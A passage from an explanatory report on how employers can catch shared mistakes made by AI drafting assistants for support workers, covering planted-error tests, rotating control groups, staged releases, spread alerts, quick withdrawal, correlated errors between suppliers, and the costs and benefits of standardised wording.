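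| Rotating group without suggestions | Control groups in medical trials | Researchers have used such groups to measure a tool's effects, not to catch its mistakes |
| Staged release | Software updates | Employers have introduced tools in stages, but not as a tested safeguard |
| Alerts | Monitoring for disease outbreaks | No known test |
| Quick withdrawal | Product recalls | No known test |

The tool can occasionally show a worker a draft with a planted mistake and block the message if the worker tries to send it uncorrected. The share of planted mistakes that workers miss gives an estimate of the share of real mistakes that would get through. In the example with 1,000 workers, 40% passed on a bad draft, which caused about 400 errors. Halving that share would halve the number of errors. One planted mistake per worker would measure the whole workforce's rate to within about three percentage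 points but give very little information about any individual. The block must never fail, so for medical messages it would be safer to use invented patients in a test inbox.

Workers should also learn what they missed. In a separate experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 315 people practised maths problems. Those who discussed them with AI "classmates" that made deliberate errors later got 48% of the answers right on their own, compared with 42% for people who had no help, but this difference could be due to chance. Those given feedback by an AI tutor got 59% right.

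A company can run the comparison described earlier continuously by turning off suggestions for a different group of workers each week, such as 50 of the 1,000. If the tool makes workers 15% faster, as it did at the American software company, keeping it from 5% of them reduces total output by only about 0.65%. The group also produces new human-written text for later training, which helps preserve variety. But workers who remember the tool's answers from the week before are still partly influenced by them.

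In a staged release, the employer gives a new version of the model to a few workers first. A bad draft that would cause 400 errors across the workforce causes only about 20 if 5% of workers have the new version. The employer can find only the faults that come up during the trial. If a question arises about once a month, a two-day trial has roughly a 6% chance of including it, so the employer should also run old questions through the new version. A staged release doesn't help when the model stays the same but a help page goes out of date.

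Software can alert staff when a phrase or recommendation suddenly spreads. For example, if 0.5% of replies about returns normally mention 60 days and the share jumps to 30% within an hour, the software can flag the jump. A person then has to decide whether the advice is wrong, because a correct answer to a new problem can spread just as fast. An alert for the exact phrase "60 days" would miss "about two months", so the software should track recommendations as well. These alerts won't catch a mistake that has been in the tool since its first day, or show that the drafts leave out a warning.

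Quick withdrawal depends on workers reporting mistakes. In the example, 60% of workers notice the bad draft. If only 2% of those report it, the first report comes after about 83 workers have seen the draft and 33 have sent the mistake. If 10% report it, those numbers fall to about 17 and seven. A report button beside the suggestion could therefore prevent much of the damage, if someone can act on a single report. The employer must then stop the tool from showing the draft, warn workers who may remember it, and use stored records to find the customers who received it. Support agents coped well with the outages described earlier, so switching off suggestions on one topic for an hour should do little harm.

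### Why a second supplier helps less than it seems

An employer could also buy a second model to check the first one's drafts and flag disagreements. Suppose each model's drafts are wrong 4% of the time. With independent errors, the second would be right in 96% of the cases where the first was wrong. But the errors of the three leading models described earlier had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the probability that both drafts are wrong is

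0.04² + 0.56 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.023

When the first draft is wrong, the second is therefore wrong too about 58% of the time (0.023 / 0.04). The check might catch only 42% of bad drafts, though it would catch more if the two wrong drafts disagreed with each other. It would miss an error that both models took from the same outdated help page. A second supplier is more useful as a backup while the employer fixes or withdraws the first tool than as a check.

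### Who pays for lost variety

Employers have good reasons to want consistent wording. It is easier to check, and customers are less likely to complain that two agents told them different things. But workers may lose their own way of being polite, and customers may get the same unhelpful answer from every agent they ask.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* describes this problem mathematically. Writers who conform gain clarity and approval, but they ignore the value their distinctive style has for others, so they may conform more than is best for the group. The same could be true of companies. In an invented example, each of ten companies can gain $5,000 a year from standard wording but loses $2,000 by sounding less distinctive. Each company that adopts the wording also costs every other company $500, because customers notice phrases less when they see them everywhere.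 Adopting the wording leaves a company $3,000 better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt it, each also loses $4,500 because of the other nine and ends up $1,500 worse off than if none had. The paper proves its result from assumptions, without data on real writers, so the real loss could be smaller or larger.

Employers will probably pay more readily to catch shared mistakes than to keep wording varied. A company that has to honour a wrong deadline saves money by catching it early. Varied wording mostly benefits other people, so the company has less reason to pay for it, especially if it slows agents down.

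### Where standard wording should win

Sometimes uniform wording is the goal. A legal notice should give every customer the same rights, and a lawyer can approve one version but not thousands. In an emergency, people have to understand an instruction immediately, so a standard "Call an ambulance now" is better than a variety of friendlier versions. Standard wording is also better for medicine doses, product recalls and the questions staff ask to confirm a caller's identity.

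For these messages, software should insert approved text that the model can't reword, and leave the worker free to write the rest. Someone must be responsible for keeping that text correct, because any mistake in it will reach everyone. The employer also needs a reliable way to decide when the text should appear, since an emergency instruction can't help if the draft leaves it out.
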